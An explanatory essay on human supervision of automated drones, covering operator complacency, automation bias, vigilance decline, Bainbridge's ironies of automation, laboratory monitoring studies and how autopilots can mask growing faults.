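# Human oversight of drones and operator complacency when automation is reliable

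## What the operator of an automated drone is asked to do

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, flies without a pilot on board. An operator on the ground may steer it by radio, but many drones now hold their own height and course, follow a programmed route and land without help. The operator's job is then to watch the drone and step in when something goes wrong. Regulators, armed forces and the people underneath rely on the operator as a safeguard.

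Human oversight has a known weakness. People tend to watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, and having little to do leaves them less ready when it fails. Engineers and psychologists encountered this problem in chemical plants, power stations and airliner cockpits long before delivery drones, and most of the vocabulary comes from those settings.

### Two flights

Take a parcel delivery in the United States. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, from a Washington research institute, sets out the present rule, Part 107: most commercial drones must stay where a pilot or a network of observers can see them, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond sight routine. It would give final authority over the flights to an "operations supervisor", according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*, while Drone U's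 *New FAA Regulations* describes a "flight coordinator" who provides tactical oversight. Both are summaries by training companies, and the text may change: Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported in early December that the final version was still under federal review. (The draft calls the company the "operator". In research on oversight the operator is the person at the console, and the company is the organisation.)

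In armed missions, Ukraine uses software called Avengers to analyse drone and camera feeds. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people check the targets, allocate scarce munitions and manage the risk of escalation. According to the same article, autonomy in most systems covers work such as steering through jamming and the final approach, while people choose the target.

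The steps below are composites. Organisations divide the work differently, but the pattern is common.

| Step | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: before take-off | Plans the route, runs the checklist | Checks weather and airspace, releases the flight |
| Delivery: cruise | Holds route, height and speed | Watches position, battery and warnings |
| Delivery: another aircraft comes close | Detects it and manoeuvres | Learns of the manoeuvre, checks the new path |
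| Delivery: drop | Hovers over the address, lowers the parcel | Watches, can call it off |
| Delivery: engine fault | Cuts electrical load, turns for home | Works out what happened, decides what to do next |
| Armed mission: search | Flies the pattern, marks possible targets in the video | Sets the area and the purpose of the search |
| Armed mission: approval | Presents a target and holds | Weighs other evidence and the risk to civilians, approves or refuses |
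| Armed mission: attack | Guides the weapon on its final approach | Watches, can abort while the radio link and the weapon allow it |

The engine-fault row is based on a real design, described in *The unseen hand*, Marchbank's feature for an Australian flight-safety magazine. The feature quotes Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia, whose company developed the small Aerosonde drone. When an engine fails, the automation takes the first emergency steps, which gives the operator some room to think.

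### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human *in the loop*, the system takes a given action only after a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the action. The Cipher Brief applies the terms to the selection of targets and the use of force. Civil usage is looser. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer and chief remote pilot whom Marchbank interviewed, uses "in the loop" for flights in which a human pilots the drone remotely and makes the decisions at every stage.

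The labels apply to individual actions rather than to a whole aircraft. The delivery drone above has a human in the loop for take-off and on the loop for cruise, but the human may have no part in collision avoidance until it is over. Marcie Langelier of the US Navy explained why at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018). The Navy planned to fit its large Triton drone with an onboard collision-avoidance system that acts by itself, because two aircraft can close on each other faster than radio signals, computers and a person on the ground can respond. The operator should learn of the manoeuvre as soon as possible afterwards. The designers still had to work out when a pilot or controller should be able to override such a decision, and how control should later pass back to the automation.

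The same split appears among weapons. Avengers keeps people in the loop for attacks. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones under rules that people set beforehand, without separate approval for each one. Whether either arrangement counts as human control in the legal sense is disputed.

Most of the operator's work in the table is *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors the automation that carries them out. Approving an attack is a different job, even when the same person does both. Supervising a flight is continuous. For hours the right response is to do nothing, and the operator fails by not noticing when action is needed. Approval is a series of separate decisions in which software presents a candidate for the operator to approve or reject, and the operator typically fails by agreeing too easily. An operator who notices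 a flight problem late may still save the aircraft, but nobody can take back a strike. Approval is also harder at high volume, and at its maximum Avengers would produce more than one candidate a minute, day and night. The load on each operator depends on how many people share the work, but The Cipher Brief reasonably asks when checking turns into rubber-stamping.

### Four stages of work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage a little, a lot or not at all, so a drone has no single level of automation.

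Avengers largely automates gathering and interpreting information, since no analyst could watch all those feeds, but people still decide whether to attack. Octopus automates all four stages for each intercept. A hobbyist's camera drone can be the reverse of Avengers, with the person looking at the picture, judging it and deciding where to go while the autopilot keeps the drone level in the wind. The National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) records a complaint from a participant at another session of the 2018 workshop that people talk about automation as if it were a single slider. Dividing the work into four stages allows the level of automation to be described separately for each.

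They also show where an operator has lost an independent check. If software gathers and interprets everything the operator sees, the operator can formally make the decision but still rely wholly on the software's interpretation. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Designers should therefore ask how automating each stage will affect the operator's workload, awareness, checking and skill.

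In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real life is frustrating. The stages are useful for describing a drone, but watching operators is a better way to learn how they use it.

### One drifting sensor, four kinds of trouble

Suppose the delivery drone's satellite-navigation receiver develops a slowly growing error. The receiver reports *x + e*, where *x* is the drone's true position and *e* is the error. The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the planned position *p*, which puts the drone at *p − e*. If the error grows sideways by one metre a minute, after twenty minutes the drone is flying twenty metres to one side of its route, while the map on the operator's screen shows it on the line. The operator can detect the fault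 only from a source independent of the receiver, such as the camera picture.

*Automation complacency* is checking automation less often than its possible failures call for, so that the operator misses failures or notices them late. For example, an operator who should compare the camera with the map every two minutes may do so only every fifteen after four hundred perfect flights. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An operator can therefore become complacent while busy answering air traffic control. A missed failure alone does not prove complacency, which has to be judged against how often a careful person would have checked.

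*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation, or not acting because the system gave none, without weighing other available evidence. For example, a drone reaches its destination and the screen shows "position confirmed, ready to release", but the camera shows the neighbour's pond. The operator can see both and approves the drop, relying on the message alone.

The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in how well people detect rare signals as they spend longer on watch. This operator still checks the camera every two minutes, as instructed, but after an hour and a half of identical pictures looks straight at a small offset between road and map without noticing it. The operator would have noticed the same offset in the first ten minutes. Unlike complacency, which can be present from the first minute of a shift, a vigilance decrement takes time to develop.

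*Situation awareness* is knowing what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who loses it might believe the drone is over an empty verge when it is over the road, and so misjudge what an emergency landing would hit. Any of the three lapses above can cause this, but so can a display without a camera picture, even if the operator does everything right. Complacency describes how an operator checks, not what they know, so an operator can lose situation awareness without being complacent.

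Researchers do not all define these terms in the same way. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct automation. They attributed errors after wrong advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency. On the broader definition given here, an operator who sees the pond and does nothing because no alarm has sounded also shows automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because shorter watches may help against a vigilance decrement, but they give no new evidence to an operator whose screen shows only the map.

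### Bainbridge's ironies

Marchbank retells an old aviation joke in which the perfect cockpit holds one human and one dog. The human's only job is to feed the dog, and the dog's job is to bite the human whenever he or she reaches for the controls. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the joke describes a bad design. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck, but her argument also applies to drones.

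The designer of an automated drone regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove them. But designers also make errors, which cause problems in operation. More important, the designer cannot remove the operator completely, because some tasks are too hard to automate. The operator is left with these tasks, an arbitrary collection that was not chosen to suit a human and may come with little support.

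A drone that can return to base on its own may still need its operator to act first, as the crash of an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, shows. Marchbank, drawing on the official investigation, reports that the ground workstation locked up 14 hours into a flight in August 2021. The drone was programmed to return to base if this happened, but the remote pilot did not cut the radio link, so it came in too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. The investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. The omission is not evidence that the pilot had stopped watching.

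What the designer leaves behind falls mainly into two jobs: monitoring the automation, and taking over when it goes wrong.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The organisation also installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge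 whether they look acceptable. Automatic control may also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the failure is beyond control. A drifting sensor is similarly hard to notice, because the autopilot's corrections keep the map looking perfect.

Takeover, when the operator takes control from the automation, requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The operator also lacks a current picture of the situation. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before controlling it, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by the time of a takeover,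 so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Her paradox is therefore that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in active control could perform. She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would not have. Many drone operators start without any such experience.

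Bainbridge allowed that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and inexpensive, which mostly removes the problem of an operator having to take over. A small drone over a field can often just land. But she gave an aircraft in the air as an example of a system that must be stabilised first, and this still holds for a large drone or one over a crowd. Where failure comes too fast for anyone to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response or, if the consequences of failure were unacceptable, no such system at all.

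Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Kathy Abbott of the FAA gave a similar example at the 2018 workshop. According to the National Academies' record, she said the US Navy found that it needed more staff than it had expected, and more senior ones, as it moved its littoral combat ships towards autonomy. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the usual remedies of training, procedures and design tend to treat human variability as a liability to control, although few of them would work without it. Bainbridge had made a similar point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

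### Endsley's automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, argued that the predicament Bainbridge described gets worse as automation improves. Her *automation conundrum*, published in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), states that as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they are less likely to be able to take over when needed. On this view, a better autopilot will not solve the problem, because reliability contributes to it.

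Trust is only one of the reasons an operator can lose track of what the drone is doing. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley lists three groups of causes: vigilance, monitoring and trust; changes in the information that reaches the operator; and the difference between active and passive processing. Because people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it, even a conscientious operator who never looks away from the screen can lose track.

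Distance makes a drone harder to monitor. According to the National Academies, Endsley told the 2018 workshop that cameras give a narrow view, sensors often do not face the direction of flight, and operators have difficulty working out where the aircraft is. She showed US Air Force data in which drones had six times the mishap rate of manned aircraft, with human factors a significant source of mishaps. That comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, since the aircraft, their missions and their controls also differ. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may have no idea that the aircraft is in hail or turbulence, and cannot smell smoke. Bannink described a spiral in which designers make up for the missing senses with automation and operators come to rely on it more.

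More reliable automation can make a drone safer overall even if its operator becomes worse at catching failures. In an invented example, the automation fails on 10 flights in 1,000 and the operator catches 90 per cent of the failures, so one goes uncaught. If a new autopilot fails only once in 1,000 flights but the operator's detection rate drops to 50 per cent, an average of half a failure per 1,000 flights goes uncaught, and the whole system is twice as safe. If the detection rate fell to zero, one failure per 1,000 flights would go uncaught, the same as before the upgrade. Experiments are needed to find how far detection falls among real operators, but an organisation that installs the new autopilot cannot keep using the old 90 per cent detection rate in its safety case.

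## Estimating how much operators monitor as reliability rises

The detection rates in the last example were made up. Measured rates come mostly from laboratory experiments in which a volunteer does several tasks at a computer while automation runs one of them. At some point the automation misses something, and the researchers record whether the volunteer notices. Across the experiments, people with other work to do miss a large share of failures. The results are less informative about how that share changes as reliability rises, because few of the experiments used automation nearly as reliable as a working aircraft's.

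### From steady automation to near-perfect automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. For some participants this rate stayed the same throughout, and for the others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with steady automation noticed about a third of the routine's failures, compared with roughly four-fifths for those whose automation kept changing.

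When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. So the failures were visible enough, and participants missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel because those tasks took their attention.

This experiment mainly compared steady with changing automation, so it shows that people monitor automation less when it is predictable, although later writers often cite it as proof that they monitor it less when it is reliable. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which no organisation would accept in a drone. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) estimated that an automated aid starts to outperform unaided people at about 75 per cent reliability. By that standard, much of the laboratory work concerns automation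 that is barely worth using.

Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to real flying by having the automation fail only once in a session. Many participants who had several tasks to do missed the failure, and they did worse when it came late in the session, a sign of the vigilance decrement.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, raised the automation's reliability to levels they considered realistic. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, and were also tested on whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, which suggests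 that experienced operators may not make up for the problem. Participants also monitored less well when the displays took more mental effort to read. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same work, adds that participants who reported more trust and more frequent use of automation monitored less well overall.

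The experiment closest to a drone operator's work is *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, missing one target and reporting one that was not there. Only 34 per cent of participants caught the missed target, while 67 per cent caught the false report. When the automation misses a target, the screen looks as it does when all is well, and the operator has no report to question.

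With 73 people and one missed target each, the 34 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A single event per person also can't show whether a third of people would nearly always catch such a failure and the rest almost never, or whether everybody has a one-in-three chance each time. The two possibilities call for different measures, because selecting better monitors could help an organisation only in the first case. Telling them apart requires several failures per person, but failures would then no longer be rare and people would start looking for them.

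Advice can fail by being absent or by being wrong, and unlike with missed targets and false reports, the omission is easier to handle. In the first-failure experiment that the previous section used for its definitions, Wickens and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with the help of an aid. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. The group without advice took longer and lost some accuracy, but the group with wrong advice lost far more accuracy. If this result carries over from process plants to the drone over the pond, a false "position confirmed, ready to release" would be more dangerous than a blank screen.

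These results can't be joined into a curve, because the tasks, displays and failures all differed. Participants in 1993 caught about a third of failures when the automation had constant reliability and missed at least one malfunction in eight. Participants in 2021 caught about a third of the targets missed by automation that almost never erred. Given the differences between the studies, the similar rates don't show that reliability is irrelevant, but reliability alone can't predict how many failures the operators of a new drone will catch. The nearest available detection rate for a rare, silent failure is one in three, from volunteers in a 40-minute session.

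### Why attention goes elsewhere

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built a model from such findings in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In the model, an operator's readiness to rely on automation depends on personal factors, such as a general attitude to machines, and on the automation itself, chiefly how reliable and consistent it is. The situation determines whether this readiness affects monitoring. An operator with nothing else to do may keep looking at the camera anyway, but one who must also answer the radio has a reason to take attention from the source that seems to need it least. That operator then looks at the camera less often, or looks without taking much in.

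When an operator skips a check, the automation is usually right, so nothing goes wrong. The operator learns that skipping is safe, relies on the automation a little more and skips more readily the next time. Psychologists call the result learned carelessness. Noticing a failure reduces the operator's trust, at least for a while.

An operator who has stopped monitoring will also miss the small failures that could have restored some caution. In a Naval Research Laboratory study, trust rose among participants who missed the automation's errors and fell among those who detected them.

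Wickens uses a related model to predict where people look. Operators are more likely to look at a display if it is salient, if they expect something to happen there and if what happens there matters, and less likely to if looking takes more effort from the eyes or head. They will therefore rarely look at a source at the edge of the workstation on which almost nothing happens, even when they know that it matters. For many drones, the only independent view of a drifting position is a source of this kind.

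The model allows for trust, but trust is only loosely related to behaviour. A 2021 presentation published by the National Academies reports that people's trust in automation correlates positively but often weakly with their dependence on it, and advises against using trust as a proxy for dependence. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure how much operators check the automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* also had little evidence on trust and eye movements to pool.

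Research on cars is adding to the evidence on monitoring. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), 34 people drove in manual and automated modes and through the handovers between them. Those with higher trust looked longer and more often at the displays inside the vehicle, especially during automation and handover. The researchers suggested that very high trust may draw attention away from the displays that matter for monitoring. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviewed a larger body of driving research and described the findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others did not. Neither work repeats the older monitoring experiments, and drivers, unlike drone operators, can look up and see directly where they are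 going.

### Are operators simply careless?

The 1993 results are hard to explain if missed failures are mainly lapses of character, which is how managers and accident reports often treat them. The participants who caught failures efficiently when they had one task were the same sort of volunteers as those who missed most failures when they had three. There is also no reason to think that the group with steady automation was lazier than the others.

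Expertise does not remove the effect either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It found automation bias in both groups too, and in teams as well as individuals. Bailey and Scerbo's participants, who got worse with experience, suggest that practice with automation that never fails may even be harmful. (Practice with failures is another matter, and belongs to training.)

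Incident reports support a similar conclusion. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 reports that pilots, controllers and others sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme, from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the largest problem of awareness in the reports, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, when the crew were so busy with a landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude.

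There is some evidence that people differ in how well they monitor automation. Gawron reports an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while tracking and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring and tracking. Questionnaire scores also correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and about 0.7 with everyday slips such as not noticing road signs, so the questionnaire seems to measure how someone's attention works more than how much they care. A correlation among 40 students is also a weak basis for choosing drone operators.

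Gawron also describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to automation that sometimes failed. In the version with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Distraction may explain part of this, but such reliance is harder to excuse because the pilots could choose whether to use the automation.

*Humans and Automation* (1997) places some of the responsibility on designers and managers, whose "abuse" of automation can promote "misuse" by operators. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. An organisation that gives one person a radio, a flight log and a silent camera feed does much to determine how often that person will look at the camera.

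### How often a careful operator would look

To judge whether an operator checks too rarely, we need some idea of how often they should check, which a simple calculation provides.

Suppose each look at the camera causes a loss of *c*, because it takes attention from other work. Failures occur at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and a failure causes a loss of *L* for each hour that it goes unnoticed. The operator looks once every *T* hours, and each look reveals any failure present.

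An hour contains 1/*T* looks, which cost *c*/*T*. A failure may begin at any moment between two looks, so on average it waits half an interval, *T*/2, before the operator sees it. Failures therefore cost *λLT*/2 per hour on average, and the total cost per hour is

*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

Frequent looks make the first term large and rare looks make the second one large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *λL*/2, equals zero, and solving for *T* gives

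*T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*))

Because the failure rate stands under a square root, a rate 100 times lower justifies checks 10 times rarer.

Suppose each look carries a penalty of 1 unit and an unnoticed failure carries a penalty of 2,000 units an hour. With one failure every 10 hours, the best interval between looks is 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If a better autopilot fails once every 1,000 hours, the best interval becomes an hour. A failure then goes unnoticed for 30 minutes on average instead of three, but the total penalty falls from 20 units an hour to 2 because failures are much rarer.

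After the upgrade, this operator takes ten times as long to notice each failure, despite never being bored, distracted or too trusting of the machine. Part of Endsley's conundrum therefore follows from dividing attention sensibly and doesn't require any psychological flaw.

How often it makes sense to check depends on whose losses are counted. Each check immediately takes effort and keeps the operator from other work, while the loss from a missed problem may fall on the organisation or on people under the flight path. An operator who feels only a hundredth of that loss will find it reasonable to wait ten times longer between checks. Urging operators to check more often does little to change this, but an organisation can make checking easier, for instance by putting the camera picture beside the map.

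The formula also requires knowing the failure rate, *λ*, which operators mostly learn from their own experience. The earlier example had an operator with 400 perfect flights. If the drone failed on average once in every 133 flights, about one operator in twenty would still see 400 flights without a failure. To that operator the failure rate looks like zero, so the formula gives an infinite interval, meaning no checks at all. The organisation has records from the whole fleet, so it is in a much better position than the operator to set the interval.

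A look may also fail to reveal a failure. If each look has only an even chance of revealing it, the failure goes unnoticed for one and a half intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval between looks then shrinks to about 58 per cent of its former length, from six minutes to three and a half. A tired operator should therefore look more often, although tired people tend to look less often.

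The formula does not work for failures that leave only seconds to act, because it assumes that loss builds up steadily with delay, as it does when a drone drifts slowly off its route. If an engine failure leaves ten seconds, an operator who looks every six minutes will look in time in about 3 per cent of cases, and one who looks every three minutes in about 6 per cent. To be sure of catching the failure, the operator would have to look at least every ten seconds and do nothing else, which people cannot keep up. Such failures therefore need either an alarm that gives enough warning or the automatic response that Bainbridge asked for.

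### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers can judge complacency only by comparing how often an operator looks with how often the best strategy requires. An operator who looks less often than that is complacent, and one who looks more often is sceptical and wastes attention that other tasks could use. Even an operator who follows the best strategy exactly will miss some failures that happen between looks, so the low detection rates found in 1993 do not by themselves show that the participants checked too little.

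Eye tracking records where operators look. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable, under high and low workload. The participants divided their gaze about equally among the displays. If the displays differed only in reliability, the formula would give the worst one about 2.4 times as many looks as the best, since it failed six times as often. The comparison is rough, because time spent looking is not the same as the number of looks. Still, the participants seem to have trusted or distrusted the system as a whole. An operator who treats a drone the same way might check its well-proven autopilot as often as its doubtful new obstacle detector, and so monitor the autopilot more than necessary and the detector too little.

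Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), that words like complacency label a failure without explaining it. An investigator concludes that a crew missed a drift because it was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the drift. No observation could disprove such an account. The Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition, which Gawron quotes, is open to this objection because it describes complacency as a "self-satisfaction" that may lead to non-vigilance, and flight recorder data cannot show whether a crew was self-satisfied.

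In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which had come under the same attack. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that a large body of experiments supports predictions made from them. Complacency meets the same standard when researchers measure how much operators check the automation. They can then predict that steady reliability and a second task will reduce checking, and test that prediction in an experiment that could prove it wrong.

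After a single accident, investigators rarely have a record of how often the operator checked the system, and hardly ever a calculation of how often they should have. Without both, "the operator became complacent" adds nothing to "the operator did not notice". It is better to report what else the operator was doing, what the screen showed and how often the organisation had asked for a check, which also helps identify what can be changed.

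### Counting the failures that nobody catches

As in the earlier comparison of two autopilots, if automation fails *F* times a year and the operator detects a fraction *d* of those failures, the operator misses *F*(1 − *d*) of them.

| Case | Failures a year | Detection rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old autopilot | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| New autopilot, same number of flights | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
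| New autopilot, four times as many flights | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |
| Old autopilot, exceptionally good operators | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |

The operator's detection rate halves with the new autopilot, but uncaught failures still fall from 20 to 6. The operator now catches only 4 failures, down from 80, so the organisation might reasonably consider spending the operator's wages on something else.

Organisations tend to use better automation to fly more, which can cancel the gain. If they make more than three and a third times as many flights, a town under the route will have more uncaught failures overhead each year than before, even though each flight is safer. The upgrade also increases uncaught failures if the old operators were good enough at detecting them. At 95 per cent detection, they would miss only 5 failures, one fewer than under the new arrangement. Few real operators will be that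 good at catching silent failures, though they might well be with noisy, obvious ones.

A safety case that used the old detection rate would estimate 2 uncaught failures a year, when the true number is 6. If the organisation then removes a parachute or gets permission to fly over houses because of that estimate, the people below may be at greater risk than before the upgrade.

Counting failures also gives each one equal weight. Engineers tend to remove the common, well-understood failures first, and those that remain may be stranger and harder for an operator to deal with. Six unusual failures could do more damage than 20 familiar ones, so an estimate has to weight each kind of failure by the harm it could do.

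### When the automation does more of the work

Reliability is how often automation gets its task right. The *degree* of automation is how much of the task it does, and a designer can raise one without the other. In the four-stage scheme described earlier, the degree goes up when automation reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. In Wickens's example of collision warnings for pilots, a display of all nearby traffic has a low degree of automation, and a system that issues a command to climb has a high one.

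In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to measure the effects of a higher degree of automation. While the automation worked, a higher degree improved performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. When it failed, people with more automation did worse. Performance was most likely to suffer when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In a talk, he conceded that the accompanying loss of situation awareness was weak, though statistically significant, and that a correlation did not prove it had caused the poorer performance.

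He also described an experiment that shows this effect. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles by hand, by hand with an orange line marking the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly through several hours of practice. On the seventh trial the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants using the autopilot had done best on the earlier trials but did worst on this one. The line alone had improved normal performance and did very little harm when it was wrong, presumably because people who were still steering had to look where they were going. For a drone, this favours software that marks the route or the object of interest over software that also decides what to do, provided that a person can decide in time.

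Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same prediction on expert operators rather than students using a robotic arm. The operators performed realistic control tasks with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and the trade-off did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation) that the study's simulation, measures and results limited what it could prove. Their best point is that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, the prediction that automation which helps more in normal operation will hurt more when it fails. If extra automation made no difference in normal operation, the study could not show whether a greater benefit there leads to greater harm when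 the automation fails.

That is a fair defence of the model, but it does not help a designer much. If more automation made no measurable difference to experts in a realistic plant, a designer cannot count on either the benefits or the costs found in the laboratory. Wickens does have some evidence from experienced people. In another experiment he described, 48 participants who had all worked in air traffic control used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another, and the participants resolved markedly fewer conflicts than when the aid was right. This shows that experience does not protect people from a first failure, but not that the harm grows with the degree of automation, because, as Wickens acknowledged, the experiment did not include a failure of the simpler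 kind of aid.

Drone operations probably vary too much for either side to be right about all of them. A crew with practised procedures and several independent instruments has much in common with a nuclear control room crew. A lone operator with one camera, a radio and an autopilot that has never failed is more like the volunteers in the 1993 study. An organisation that relies on such an operator should expect the larger drop in monitoring until its own tests show otherwise.

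## Making the automation's actions and failures visible

An operator who checks the screen only occasionally depends on what each check shows. Much automation keeps the drone flying normally while a fault grows, so even a careful check reveals little.

### How a working autopilot hides a fault

An autopilot compares the aircraft's heading, height and bank with their target values and moves the controls to correct any difference. Suppose a twin-engined drone slowly loses power on one side. The drone starts to turn towards the weak engine, the autopilot steers the other way, and the drone stays on course. If correcting the fault takes another half a degree of control surface movement every minute, and the surface can move 20 degrees, the display shows a normal flight for 40 minutes. Then the surface reaches its limit, the drone begins to roll, and the operator suddenly has to deal with a fault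 that began 40 minutes earlier.

If the correction that a fault demands grows at a rate *r* and the controls can supply at most *M*, the flight path looks right until time *M*/*r*, so an operator watching only the path can't see the fault before then. Displaying the correction would show the fault growing from the first minute. If the controls would reach their limit after 40 minutes, a warning at half the limit would come after 20 and leave the operator 20 more to find the cause.

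Bainbridge had already pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure. Norman (1989) made this point central to *The "Problem" of Automation*, arguing that industry's problem was too little feedback from automation rather than too much automation. One of his cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman's account simplifies the accident somewhat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew knew about the engine, but that the captain was preoccupied with it, relied too much on the autopilot and failed to monitor his instruments. The crew did not notice how hard the autopilot was working.

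In another of Norman's cases, an airliner was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the wings level as they went out of balance, without alerting the crew that it was doing so. The crew found out only because the second officer noticed that a tank that should have been full was emptying, and the captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Norman asks what would have happened if the first officer had been flying by hand. The first officer would probably have remarked that he seemed to be correcting more and more, and somebody would have wondered why.

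Norman also supported his argument with an accident that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The captain seldom answered the first officer's calls even normally, so his silence did not alert the first officer. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Lack of feedback can evidently make a human colleague as hard to supervise as an autopilot.

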